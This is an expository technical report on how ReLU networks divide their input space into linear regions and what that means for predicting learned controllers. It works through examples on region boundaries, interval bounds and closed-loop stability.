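# Linear regions of ReLU networks and the predictability of learned controllers

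## What is a linear region, and what is a learned controller?

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear part is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The network divides its input space into cells with flat walls, called linear regions. Inside each cell, the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Engineers use such networks as learned controllers, which take the state of a physical system (such as the angle and speed of a pendulum) and return the force or voltage to apply. While the state stays inside one cell, the controller is linear feedback, and engineers can predict its behavior with a few lines of matrix algebra. When the state crosses a wall, the controller switches to a different linear law. How much this structure helps with prediction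 in practice depends on where training puts the walls and how often the system crosses them.

Hahnloser and co-workers proposed the ReLU in 2000, and Nair and Hinton first applied it to neural networks in 2010, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023). Experiments soon showed that it performed about as well as the smooth activation functions then in use.

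### The affine map of a region

A feed-forward network passes its input x through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products together with a constant, its bias, and applies the ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). With the weights of each layer in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, a network with two hidden layers computes

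z₁ = W₁x + b₁, h₁ = σ(z₁)

z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, h₂ = σ(z₂)

u = W₃h₂ + b₃

The output layer has no ReLU. The numbers in z₁ and z₂ are called pre-activations. A neuron is on (or active) when its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on and which are off, and an activation region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

Now fix a pattern. Let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. An active neuron outputs its pre-activation and an inactive one outputs zero, so σ(z₁) equals D₁z₁ everywhere in the region. Substituting layer by layer gives

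u = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Fx + g

with F = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and g = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

Each further layer adds another factor of the same form, and *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the formula for any depth. The zeros in D₁ cancel the columns of W₂ that belong to inactive neurons, so setting those columns to zero and multiplying the weight matrices also gives F. The constant g makes the map affine rather than strictly linear. Most authors still say "linear" for convenience, as Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) acknowledge doing in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

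The same substitution gives the boundaries of each activation region. A first-layer neuron i is active where row i of W₁x + b₁ is positive, and inactive where that row is zero or negative. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the second layer's pre-activation is the affine function W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂, so each of its rows also gives one linear inequality, greater than zero for an active neuron and at most zero for an inactive one. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove by induction over the layers that the inputs satisfying all these inequalities are exactly the inputs with the chosen pattern. Each hidden neuron contributes one inequality, which restricts the input to one side of a flat surface. Every activation region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it a convex polyhedron,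 or a polytope if it is bounded.

Two details cause trouble when people turn this into code. The first is how to classify inputs that sit exactly on a wall. Stargalla and colleagues count a pre-activation of zero as off, while Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, count it as on. The output is the same either way, because the affine functions on both sides agree at the wall. The second, more important detail is that the general formula Karg and Lucia print for a region lists inequalities only for the active neurons, so the resulting set is too large whenever an inactive neuron supplies one of the walls.

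### Three neurons by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer with three neurons p, q and r:

p = max(0, x₁ + 1)

q = max(0, x₂ + 1)

r = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

u = 0.5p − 0.5q + r − 1

Each neuron switches on or off along the line where its pre-activation is zero. For p this is the vertical line x₁ = −1, and p is on to the right of it. For q it is the horizontal line x₂ = −1, and q is on above it. For r it is the line through (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and r is on below it. The three lines enclose a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which contains the origin.

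Three neurons allow eight on/off patterns, but only seven occur, so there are seven regions. The three neurons can't all be off at once, because x₁ and x₂ would both have to be −1 or less while their sum was 1 or more.

| p, q, r | Where | Output u |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | the triangle | −0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ |
| on, on, off | x₁ > −1, x₂ > −1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1 |
| on, off, on | x₁ > −1, x₂ ≤ −1, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | −0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 |
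| off, on, on | x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ > −1, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5 |
| on, off, off | x₂ ≤ −1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.5x₁ − 0.5 |
| off, on, off | x₁ ≤ −1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | −0.5x₂ − 1.5 |
| off, off, on | x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≤ −1 | −x₁ − x₂ |

In the triangle every neuron is on, so u = 0.5(x₁ + 1) − 0.5(x₂ + 1) + (1 − x₁ − x₂) − 1 = −0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂. The constants cancel, so the map is linear in the strict sense on this region. On the other side of the sloping line, r is off, so u = 0.5(x₁ + 1) − 0.5(x₂ + 1) − 1 = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1. The two formulas agree on the line itself. For example, both give −0.5 at (1, 0).

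The table also shows why inactive neurons matter. Without r's inequality, the second row would describe the whole quadrant to the upper right of (−1, −1), including the triangle. In the last three rows, however, one of the three inequalities follows from the other two and can be dropped. Huchette and colleagues work through a similar example with less simple coefficients and also find seven regions, the most that three lines can divide a plane into.

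### When activation regions merge

A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes one affine function. If the output weight of r were 0 instead of 1, the neuron would still switch on and off along its line, so the network would still have seven activation regions. But the switching would no longer affect the output, so the network would have only four linear regions, the quadrants around (−1, −1), each with a different affine function.

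A zero weight is the simplest reason for a missing kink, but two neurons that switch along the same line can also cancel each other's kinks. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t for every t, a pair of neurons with opposite pre-activations and opposite output weights leaves no kink. Stargalla and colleagues give an exact test for networks with one hidden layer. They group the neurons that switch along the same line, pick one as the reference, and write each pre-activation in the group as a multiple c of the reference's. If a is a neuron's output weight, the kink disappears exactly when the sum of a·c over the neurons with positive c equals the sum over those with negative c.

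In deeper networks, a later layer can block the effect of an earlier one. Stargalla and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) for inputs x and y. One first-layer neuron switches on where x becomes positive. Below the x-axis, this changes only the pre-activation of a second-layer neuron that is off on both sides, so the output stays −y. The output is also −y in the wedge between the positive x-axis and the diagonal y = x. Three activation regions therefore form a single linear region, the lower half-plane plus the wedge, which is not convex. The network has seven activation patterns (two of them occur only on half-lines, with no area), and its function has three linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe the extreme case, in which an entire layer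 is off and many activation regions collapse into one.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses the name "Linear Region Assumption" for the condition that the two notions coincide. Published counts need some care because definitions differ. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, and Huchette and colleagues use the term for what this report calls an activation region. Of the six definitions, counting activation patterns always gives the largest number or ties for it.

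### The closed loop

Control theory describes a physical system by its state, a list of numbers such as position and velocity that suffices to predict what happens next. At regular intervals a controller reads the state x and returns an input u, such as a force. The simplest useful model is linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu

Here x⁺ is the state one time step later, and the matrices A and B describe the system. Most real systems are nonlinear, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear model can approximate them near an operating point. The system and its controller, each taking the other's output as input, form the closed loop. Machine learning researchers usually call a controller a "policy".

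Linear feedback has the form u = −Kx, where the matrix K is called the gain. Substituting this into the model gives x⁺ = (A − BK)x, so k steps multiply the starting state by the k-th power of A − BK. Whether these powers shrink or grow depends on the eigenvalues of A − BK, the factors by which it scales its characteristic directions. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is the spectral radius. If it is below 1, the state decays to zero from every starting point, and if it is above 1, the state grows without bound from some of them.

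The three-neuron network can play the controller of a cart on a frictionless track. Let x₁ be the cart's position, x₂ its velocity and u its acceleration, in units that make the model

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u

Inside the triangle the network is linear feedback with gain K = (0.5, 1.5). The matrix A − BK has rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5) and eigenvalues 0 and 0.5. Its spectral radius is therefore 0.5, and after the first step, position and velocity halve with every step as long as the state remains in the triangle. Across the sloping line, which is one of the network's switching lines, the control law diverges because the closed-loop matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) and a spectral radius of 1.5. A cart that starts there at position 3 with zero velocity reaches 3.5 after two steps and 4.25 after three, and never comes back.

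The triangle is the cart's equilibrium region, the activation region that contains the state where the system is meant to rest. A stable matrix on that region does not guarantee that the state stays inside it. From (−0.8, −0.8), the next state is (−1.6, 0.8), which lies beyond the line of p, although the cart returns to the triangle one step later. The guarantee requires a forward-invariant set, which Schoellig and colleagues define as a set that every trajectory starting in it never leaves. The part of the triangle where x₁ + x₂ is greater than −1 has this property. If s is the sum x₁ + x₂, the closed loop sends the state to (s, −0.5s), whose sum is 0.5s. When s lies between −1 and 1, this new state satisfies every inequality that defines the set.

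The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard way to choose a gain. It minimises the sum over all future steps of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set how heavily to penalise being away from rest and using the input. Without constraints, one fixed gain is optimal for every state. With limits on the state or the input, that gain satisfies them only in a region around the resting point.

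At each step, model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem over a short horizon, subject to constraints, then applies the first input and repeats from the next state. Karg and Lucia recall that, for a linear system with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the resulting map from state to input is piecewise linear. ReLU networks also compute piecewise linear functions, which makes them a natural stand-in for the MPC controller.

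### How controllers learn

Engineers replace an optimisation with a trained network mostly for speed. The network often runs much faster and takes the same time at every step. In imitation learning, an engineer runs an expert (an MPC solver or a person) on many states, records the input it chooses for each, and trains a network to reproduce the pairs. Karg and Lucia trained a network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons to imitate an MPC with a horizon of three steps. The network steered the system much as intended, but did not bring it exactly to rest until they adjusted the last layer. Such small fitting errors are the main worry with imitation. In *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) derive an error bound and use it to design training data that keeps the error within a chosen limit. They test the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

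Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network tries control inputs, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the expected total reward. Cohan and colleagues, for example, trained networks with 32 to 192 hidden neurons on four simulated movement tasks, including a running "half-cheetah", for two million time steps each. The approach needs very little prior knowledge but a great deal of data. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the system as "none intrinsic".

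In their basic forms, both methods score a controller only by how well it matches the expert or how much reward it collects. The matrix F, the constant g and the walls of each region are by-products of training, and an engineer who wants them has to compute them from the trained weights.

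## How do weights and biases set where the boundaries lie?

A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more, which is a flat surface with one dimension less than the input space. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary and so sets its orientation. The weights and bias together set its distance from the origin.

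### The distance formula

The shortest way from the origin to the boundary runs along w. A point t·w lies on the boundary when t‖w‖² + b = 0, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. So t = −b/‖w‖², and the length of t·w is

distance = |b| / ‖w‖

No boundary point is closer to the origin than |b| / ‖w‖, because every boundary point has |w·x| = |b|, and |w·x| never exceeds ‖w‖‖x‖. The distance from any other point v to the boundary is |w·v + b| / ‖w‖. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) use this formula in *Batch Normalization Explained* to measure how far a layer's boundaries lie from the training data.

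| Weights | Bias | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 10 | 10/5 = 2 |
| (3, 4) | 20 | 20/5 = 4 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 10/10 = 1 |
| (6, 8) | 20 | 20/10 = 2 |

Doubling a neuron's bias doubles the boundary's distance from the origin, and doubling its incoming weights halves that distance. Doubling both leaves the boundary in place and doubles the neuron's output. Halving the outgoing weights as well then leaves the function computed by the whole network unchanged (Rolnick and Körding, 2019, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*). The bias alone therefore doesn't determine how far the boundary is from the origin. The neuron is on at the origin if its bias is positive and off if the bias is negative.

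### Normalised inputs

Most training programs normalise each input xᵢ before the network receives it, by subtracting a mean mᵢ and dividing by a standard deviation sᵢ. For a neuron that computes w·x′ + b on the normalised input x′, this has the same effect as using the original input and changing the weights to wᵢ/sᵢ and the bias to b − Σ wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ.

Suppose the input is an angle with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 radians, and a neuron computes max(0, x′ + 0.5), where x′ is the normalised angle. In terms of the angle x in radians, this is max(0, 10x − 1.5), so the boundary lies at 0.15 radians. The stored weight of 1 and bias of 0.5 give a boundary at −0.5, but that value is in normalised units. Anyone who wants distances in physical units has to fold the normalisation into the first layer before using the formula.

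The means and standard deviations often change during training, which moves the boundaries in the physical state space even if the weights stay fixed. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the training program stops updating these statistics after 100 million samples and stores them with the robot controller. Those controllers use a smooth activation function and have no linear regions, but a ReLU controller's statistics also need to be fixed and stored with it.

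Batch normalisation does something similar inside the network. During training, it subtracts the mean over a small batch of examples from each neuron's pre-activation, divides the result by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, and *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the layer is then equivalent to an ordinary layer with different weights and biases.

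During training, the neuron's own bias has no effect, because subtracting the batch mean cancels it. The boundary's distance from the centre of the batch is |β/γ| times the standard deviation of the pre-activation, divided by ‖w‖ (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Since β usually starts at zero, every first-layer boundary initially passes through the centre of the batch. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that this choice of mean minimises the total squared distance between the boundaries and the data. That may help a classifier, but for a controller whose training states cluster around the resting point, it puts the boundaries where an engineer would least want them.

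### When a ball fits inside one region

Consider all inputs within distance R of the origin. Over this ball, w·x takes every value between −R‖w‖ and R‖w‖, so the pre-activation runs from b − R‖w‖ to b + R‖w‖. It keeps one sign throughout exactly when

|b| > R‖w‖

If every neuron of a one-layer network satisfies this inequality, no boundary touches the ball, and the network is affine on it. The largest possible R is the smallest of the distances |b|/‖w‖. In the three-neuron controller, the boundaries of p and q lie at distance 1 from the origin, and that of r lies at 1/√2, about 0.71. The boundary of r is the closest, so any ball around the origin with a radius below 1/√2 fits inside the triangle.

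Limits on a physical system more often form a box, such as one range for an angle and another for a speed. For a box that extends a distance ρ from the origin along each axis, Qi and colleagues prove that a boundary cuts the box exactly when |b| is smaller than ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. For r that sum is 2, so the largest uncut box has ρ = 0.5, and its corner (0.5, 0.5) lies on r's line.

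Each additional neuron can place another boundary near a given input. In an earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick give a lower bound on the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary in a network with random weights. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. It also shrinks when the gradients are larger or the biases are more tightly clustered around one value, much as |b|/‖w‖ would suggest.

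### Why deeper boundaries bend

Now let the outputs of p, q and r feed a second hidden layer with two neurons:

s = max(0, p + q − 1)

t = max(0, p + q + r − 2)

The boundary of s lies where p + q = 1. Inside the triangle both p and q are on, so this is the line x₁ + x₂ = −1, which runs from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). To the left of x₁ = −1, p is off, so the condition becomes q = 1, which gives the horizontal line x₂ = 0. Below x₂ = −1, q is off, and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. The three pieces form one unbroken line with two bends, one on the boundary of p and the other on the boundary of q.

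The same thing happens in any network. Within one region of the first layer, a second-layer pre-activation is affine, so its boundary is flat. Crossing a first-layer neuron's boundary switches one entry of the matrix D₁ between 0 and 1. This adds or removes one term in the pre-activation's gradient, the first-layer neuron's weight vector times its weight into the second-layer neuron. The pre-activation is continuous, so the two flat pieces of the second-layer boundary meet at the first-layer boundary, but at an angle.

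Hanin and Rolnick prove that a boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding add that, in a fully connected network whose activation regions and linear regions coincide, a boundary does bend at every such meeting, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. The size of the bend determines the weight between the two neurons, which Rolnick and Körding used to reconstruct weights of small networks from their outputs alone.

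Because of the bends, |b|/‖w‖ with a deeper neuron's own weights isn't a distance in the input space. But there is an exact formula for the distance from any particular input x to the edge of its region. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) write each hidden neuron's pre-activation in that region as an affine function v·x + a. The distance is the smallest value of |v·x + a| / ‖v‖ over all hidden neurons. One pass through the network yields every v and a.

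At the origin of the five-neuron example, s has v = (1, 1) and a = 1, which gives 0.71, the same as r. For t, the sum p + q + r equals 3 everywhere in the triangle, so v is zero and t adds no wall there. The second layer therefore leaves the limit at 0.71.

### Interval bounds

Often an engineer starts from a fixed set of states, which may well contain several regions, and asks which neurons can switch within it. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, over the whole set is a stable neuron. The cheapest way to find stable neurons is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe the steps:

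1. Describe the input box by its centre c and its radius δ, half the width along each axis.
2. For a layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new centre Wc + b and the new radius |W|δ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. Apply the ReLU to the lower and upper ends of each interval, and pass the results to the next layer.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) calls a neuron stably active if its lower bound is zero or more, and stably inactive if its upper bound is zero or less. If every neuron is stable, the whole box lies in one activation region, except for any points exactly on a wall.

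For the box with x₁ and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, the calculation runs as follows.

| Neuron | Centre | Radius | Interval before the ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | on |
| q | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | on |
| r | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | on |
| s | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | on |
| t | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 to 2.6 | undecided |

The bounds for s are exact, but those for t are far too wide, since t's pre-activation equals 1 throughout the box. For a box of radius ρ, the lower bound for t is 1 − 4ρ. Interval bounds can therefore prove that the box lies in a single region only up to ρ = 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5.

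The variable x₁ reaches t along two paths, through p with a factor of +1 and through r with a factor of −1. These effects cancel, but the layer-by-layer method adds the radii as though p and r could reach their worst values at the same time. The true radius for a stretch of linear layers is |W₂W₁|δ, while the layer-by-layer method gives |W₂||W₁|δ. Mao and colleagues prove that in a two-layer linear network the two agree for every box only if, for each pair of input and output, all the nonzero paths between them have the same sign. Networks with only non-negative weights meet this condition, but this restriction considerably limits what they can compute.

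Each layer repeats the error on intervals that are already too wide. This happens even without a ReLU, as rotations show. When a square of radius 1 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has radius 1.41. When that box is turned by another 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has radius 2. The true radius is still 1, because the two turns make a quarter-turn, which maps the original square onto itself. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that for random rotations in n dimensions, the box grows by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer. With 100 neurons per layer that factor is about 8, so after three layers the computed radius is around 500, while the true one is still around 8.

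Mao and colleagues measure the problem by tightness, the true radius divided by the computed one. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and 500 neurons between them, tightness is 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Ordinary training doesn't fix this. In a small convolutional image classifier that they trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes), tightness was 0.001, so the computed intervals were growing about a thousand times too fast.

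Smaller weights help here, as they do in the distance formula. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that interval widths pass through the absolute values of the weights and that the ReLU can't widen them, so removing weights narrows the bounds. Krukowski and colleagues get tighter bounds by carrying each neuron's value forward as an affine expression in the inputs, plus an error term for each ReLU that may switch. In the example, p + q + r − 2 then simplifies to 1 before any interval is computed, which shows that t is stable. Solving a separate optimisation problem for each bound is another option, but it takes far more time.

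### What happens when all the biases are zero

If all biases are zero, the distance formula gives zero for every first-layer neuron, so their boundaries all pass through the origin. The boundaries of deeper neurons do too, because a zero input produces a zero pre-activation in every layer.

Without biases, each region is a convex cone with its tip at the origin. For any positive number c, max(0, w·(cx)) = c·max(0, w·x), so multiplying the input by c multiplies every neuron's output by c and switches no neuron on or off. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that the whole network N satisfies N(cx) = cN(x), and that a region containing x also contains the entire ray from the origin through x. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) likewise describes the regions of a single ReLU layer without biases as unbounded pyramids with one corner, and says that with biases they can have corners anywhere.

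No activation region can surround the origin in such a network, because the ball condition would require 0 > R‖w‖, which fails for every radius R. This is awkward for a controller because the origin is usually the state in which the system should rest, and the controller can apply different gains after a small push to the left than after a small push to the right.

In the earlier cart example, removing the biases (including the −1 in the output) leaves the controller with three boundary lines through the origin and six cones. The gains in these cones are those in the last six rows of the earlier table, without the constants. The triangle, the cart's equilibrium region, shrinks to a point. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the controller applies u = 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. A cart that starts in that quadrant never leaves it, and after the first step its position and velocity grow by half with every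 step, no matter how close to rest it began.

The one exception is a zero-bias network whose neurons cancel in the form max(0, t) − max(0, −t), which needs no biases. Such a network can still have one linear region around the origin.

Networks with biases turn out to be close relatives of zero-bias networks. Hanin and Rolnick's argument is a change of scale. Let N′ be the network N with every bias, in every layer, divided by c. Then

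N(cx) = cN′(x)

and N at cx has the same activation pattern as N′ at x. If c is large, the biases of N′ are nearly zero. So far from the origin, any ReLU network behaves almost like its zero-bias version. On a map a thousand units wide, the seven regions of the three-neuron controller look like six cones with a dot in the middle. The same argument proves that removing the biases never increases the number of activation regions.

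The identity, read in the other direction, extends the distance formula to networks of any depth. Multiplying all the biases by c enlarges the whole map of regions by a factor of c, so a single-region ball of radius R around the origin becomes one of radius cR. Scaling the weights affects each layer differently. In a network with three hidden layers, doubling every weight produces the same regions as dividing the first hidden layer's biases by 2, the second's by 4 and the third's by 8.

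Small biases have the same effect as a large distance from the origin. Hanin and Rolnick typically start their networks with biases of standard deviation 0.001 and weights scaled to give first-layer weight vectors a length of about 1.4. A typical first-layer boundary then passes within about 0.0007 of the origin. In their plots of such a network, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, all regions outside a small radius are infinite and close to cones. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) describes the same pattern in maxout networks, a generalisation of ReLU networks, where with small biases most regions are cones and the rest are small and lie around the origin. The plots can mislead because a slice that misses the origin cuts through the cones and makes many infinite regions look finite.

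When a controller's biases are small, its small linear regions cluster around the resting state. As the biases grow during training, the radius of this cluster grows.

### Neurons that never switch

Large biases produce stable neurons. The simplest case is a neuron with a weight of 1 and one input between −1 and 1. *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron* (Liu, 2026) uses this case as a test problem. The neuron switches at −b/w, which here equals −b. If the bias is above 1, the switching point lies to the left of all the inputs and the neuron is always on. If the bias is below −1, the switching point lies to the right and the neuron is always off. An always-on neuron is linear and an always-off neuron can be deleted, so neither adds a boundary within the input range. The always-off state tends to be permanent, because a neuron that is off for every training input receives no gradient to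 move it.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the set of inputs considered. Over a small enough box, nearly all neurons are stable. Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the image classifiers and tiny perturbations common in robustness research. A controller's operating range is usually much larger than such a perturbation. Over the whole input space, a first-layer neuron with non-zero weights is never stable, because there are inputs on both sides of its hyperplane.

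Deeper neurons can be stable everywhere, because they receive the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If a deeper neuron's incoming weights and bias are also non-negative, its pre-activation can't fall below zero, and its ReLU does nothing. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, point out that such a neuron is linear and can be removed without changing the network's output. Its incoming weights, multiplied by its outgoing weights, become connections from the layer before it to the layer after it, and its bias moves into the biases of the later layer.

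The test is sufficient but not necessary. Neuron t, which adds the outputs of p, q and r and has a bias of −2, fails the test but is on for every input. The pre-activations of p, q and r always sum to 3, and a ReLU's output is never less than its pre-activation, so the three outputs sum to at least 3 and t's pre-activation is at least 1. If t feeds the output with weight 0.3, we can delete t without changing the network's output by adding 0.3 to the output weights of p, q and r and subtracting 0.6 from the output bias.

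Dobler and Lemmerich then looked for neurons that pass the test in networks trained on 61 classification tasks. Only five networks had neurons whose weights and bias were all positive, 18 neurons in total. All 18 were in the first hidden layer, where inputs can be negative, so none was provably linear. Removing a few linear neurons can also make a network larger, because the direct connections that replace them need their own weights. For a layer between neighbours of 128 and 256 neurons, their formula shows that the network shrinks only if at least 86 linear neurons are removed.

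Their practical method therefore selects neurons that are on for most of the inputs in a sample and replaces them with direct connections. Most of the 61 networks kept their accuracy when compressed to a quarter of their size, though a few became much less accurate. Treating a nearly stable neuron as stable is an approximation, as *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. It removes a boundary that the original network still has, so a guarantee for the compressed controller doesn't automatically hold for the original.

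## Why is a controller easier to predict when it stays in one region?

A useful prediction of a trained controller's behavior covers every starting state of interest and all future steps. If the state stays in one region, one matrix is enough to make that prediction. Simulation runs can't provide it, however many there are, because each covers only one starting state for a limited time.

### One formula for the whole future

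On a region where the network computes u = Fx + g, the system x⁺ = Ax + Bu becomes

x⁺ = Mx + Bg, with M = A + BF

Unless 1 is an eigenvalue of M, exactly one state x* stays where it is under this law, namely x* = (I − M)⁻¹Bg, where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting x* = Mx* + Bg from the equation above gives x⁺ − x* = M(x − x*). Writing x(k) for the state after k steps, we get

x(k) = x* + Mᵏ(x(0) − x*)

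If the spectral radius of M is below 1, the state approaches x*, and the spectral radius is the long-run decay rate per step. At a rate of 0.949, for example, the distance to x* halves about every 13 steps.

The state can settle at x* only if x* lies in the region. In *Lyapunov-Based Feedback Control of Border Collision Bifurcations in Piecewise Smooth Systems*, Hassouneh and Abed (2004) call a resting point outside its own region "virtual". A state heading for a virtual resting point crosses the region's boundary before it arrives. If the target is the origin, g must be zero on the equilibrium region. The stability lemma of Karg and Lucia requires this and a spectral radius below 1, and ordinary training guarantees neither. When g is slightly different from zero, the formula for x* gives the resulting steady error.

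For the three-neuron cart controller, M² = 0.5M inside the triangle, so the state after k steps is 0.5ᵏ⁻¹ times (s, −0.5s). Here s is again the sum of the starting position and velocity. A cart that starts at position 0.4 with velocity 0.2 has s = 0.6, so after ten steps its position is 0.6/512, or about 0.0012.

Disturbances are just as easy to handle. Suppose a steady wind adds w to the cart's acceleration at every step. The cart then comes to rest at position 2w, so twice the wind causes twice the offset. If the wind varies, the effects of the separate gusts add up:

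x(k) = Mᵏx(0) + Mᵏ⁻¹d(0) + … + Md(k−2) + d(k−1)

where d(j) is the disturbance at step j, here (0, w). The sum s now follows s⁺ = 0.5s + w. If s starts between −1 and 1 and the wind never exceeds 0.5 in either direction, s stays between −1 and 1, and the cart never leaves the triangle.

With a steady wind of 0.6, the formula would put the resting position at 1.2, which is outside the triangle. From rest at the origin, the cart moves through (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.15), which is across the sloping wall. Beyond that wall, s follows s⁺ = 1.5s − 0.4 and grows without limit. So a wind 20% above the largest safe value makes the cart diverge instead of settling at a small offset, and extrapolating from the response inside the region would not predict this.

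Measurement errors also have a predictable effect: if the sensors report x + e instead of x, the input changes by exactly Fe. The measured state must also stay in the region, because it is what the network receives. A velocity reading that is 0.1 too high changes the cart's input by −0.15, and the cart settles at position −0.3. A position reading that is 0.1 too high makes it settle at −0.1, where the sensor reads zero. On the other side of the sloping wall, the same position error changes the input in the opposite direction, because the first entry of F switches from −0.5 to 0.5.

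### Two stable laws, one diverging loop

It is tempting to check the matrix of every region separately and call the controller stable if all the spectral radii are below 1. A controller with a single neuron shows why this fails. Let

x⁺ = Ax + (u, 0), u = −1.3·max(0, x₁)

where A has rows (−0.3, 1) and (−0.9, 0). The neuron has no bias, so its wall is the vertical line x₁ = 0, which passes through the origin. To the left of the wall the neuron is off and the closed-loop matrix is L = A. To the right it is on, and the matrix R has rows (−1.6, 1) and (−0.9, 0).

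The eigenvalues of L solve λ² + 0.3λ + 0.9 = 0, and those of R solve λ² + 1.6λ + 0.9 = 0. Each equation has a pair of complex conjugate solutions whose product is 0.9, so both matrices have spectral radius √0.9, about 0.949. This is less than 1, so either law on its own would bring every state to rest.

Now start at (−1, −0.74):

| Step | State | Neuron | Next matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −0.74) | off | L |
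| 1 | (−0.44, 0.9) | off | L |
| 2 | (1.032, 0.396) | on | R |
| 3 | (−1.2552, −0.9288) | off | L |

After three steps the state points in almost the same direction as before and is about 1.255 times as long. The matrix for all three steps, RL², has rows (1.566, −0.42) and (0.729, 0.27). Its trace of 1.836 and determinant of 0.729 give eigenvalues of about 1.255 and 0.581. The eigenvector for 1.255 is about (−1, −0.74). Without a bias, scaling the state doesn't change which side of the wall it visits at each step, so the pattern repeats forever. After 30 steps the state is almost ten times its original size.

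Like this one, almost every starting state diverges, however close it is to the origin. The state decays only along three rays, which are given by the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.581. From every other direction, it drifts towards the growing pattern.

To see where the growth comes from, take the function

V(x) = x₁² − x₁x₂/3 + x₂²/0.9

Substituting the left-hand law gives V(Lx) = 0.9x₁² − 0.3x₁x₂ + x₂² = 0.9·V(x), so every step taken to the left of the wall reduces V by exactly 10%. Over the three steps in the table, V falls from 1.362 to 1.226 and then to 1.103, but the third step, with the neuron on, raises it to 2.145, which more than cancels the two reductions. The right-hand law also has a function that shrinks at every step under that law, x₁² − (16/9)x₁x₂ + x₂²/0.9, but its level curves are much longer and thinner ellipses than those of V. Because the ellipses differ in shape,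 a step that reduces one function can increase the other.

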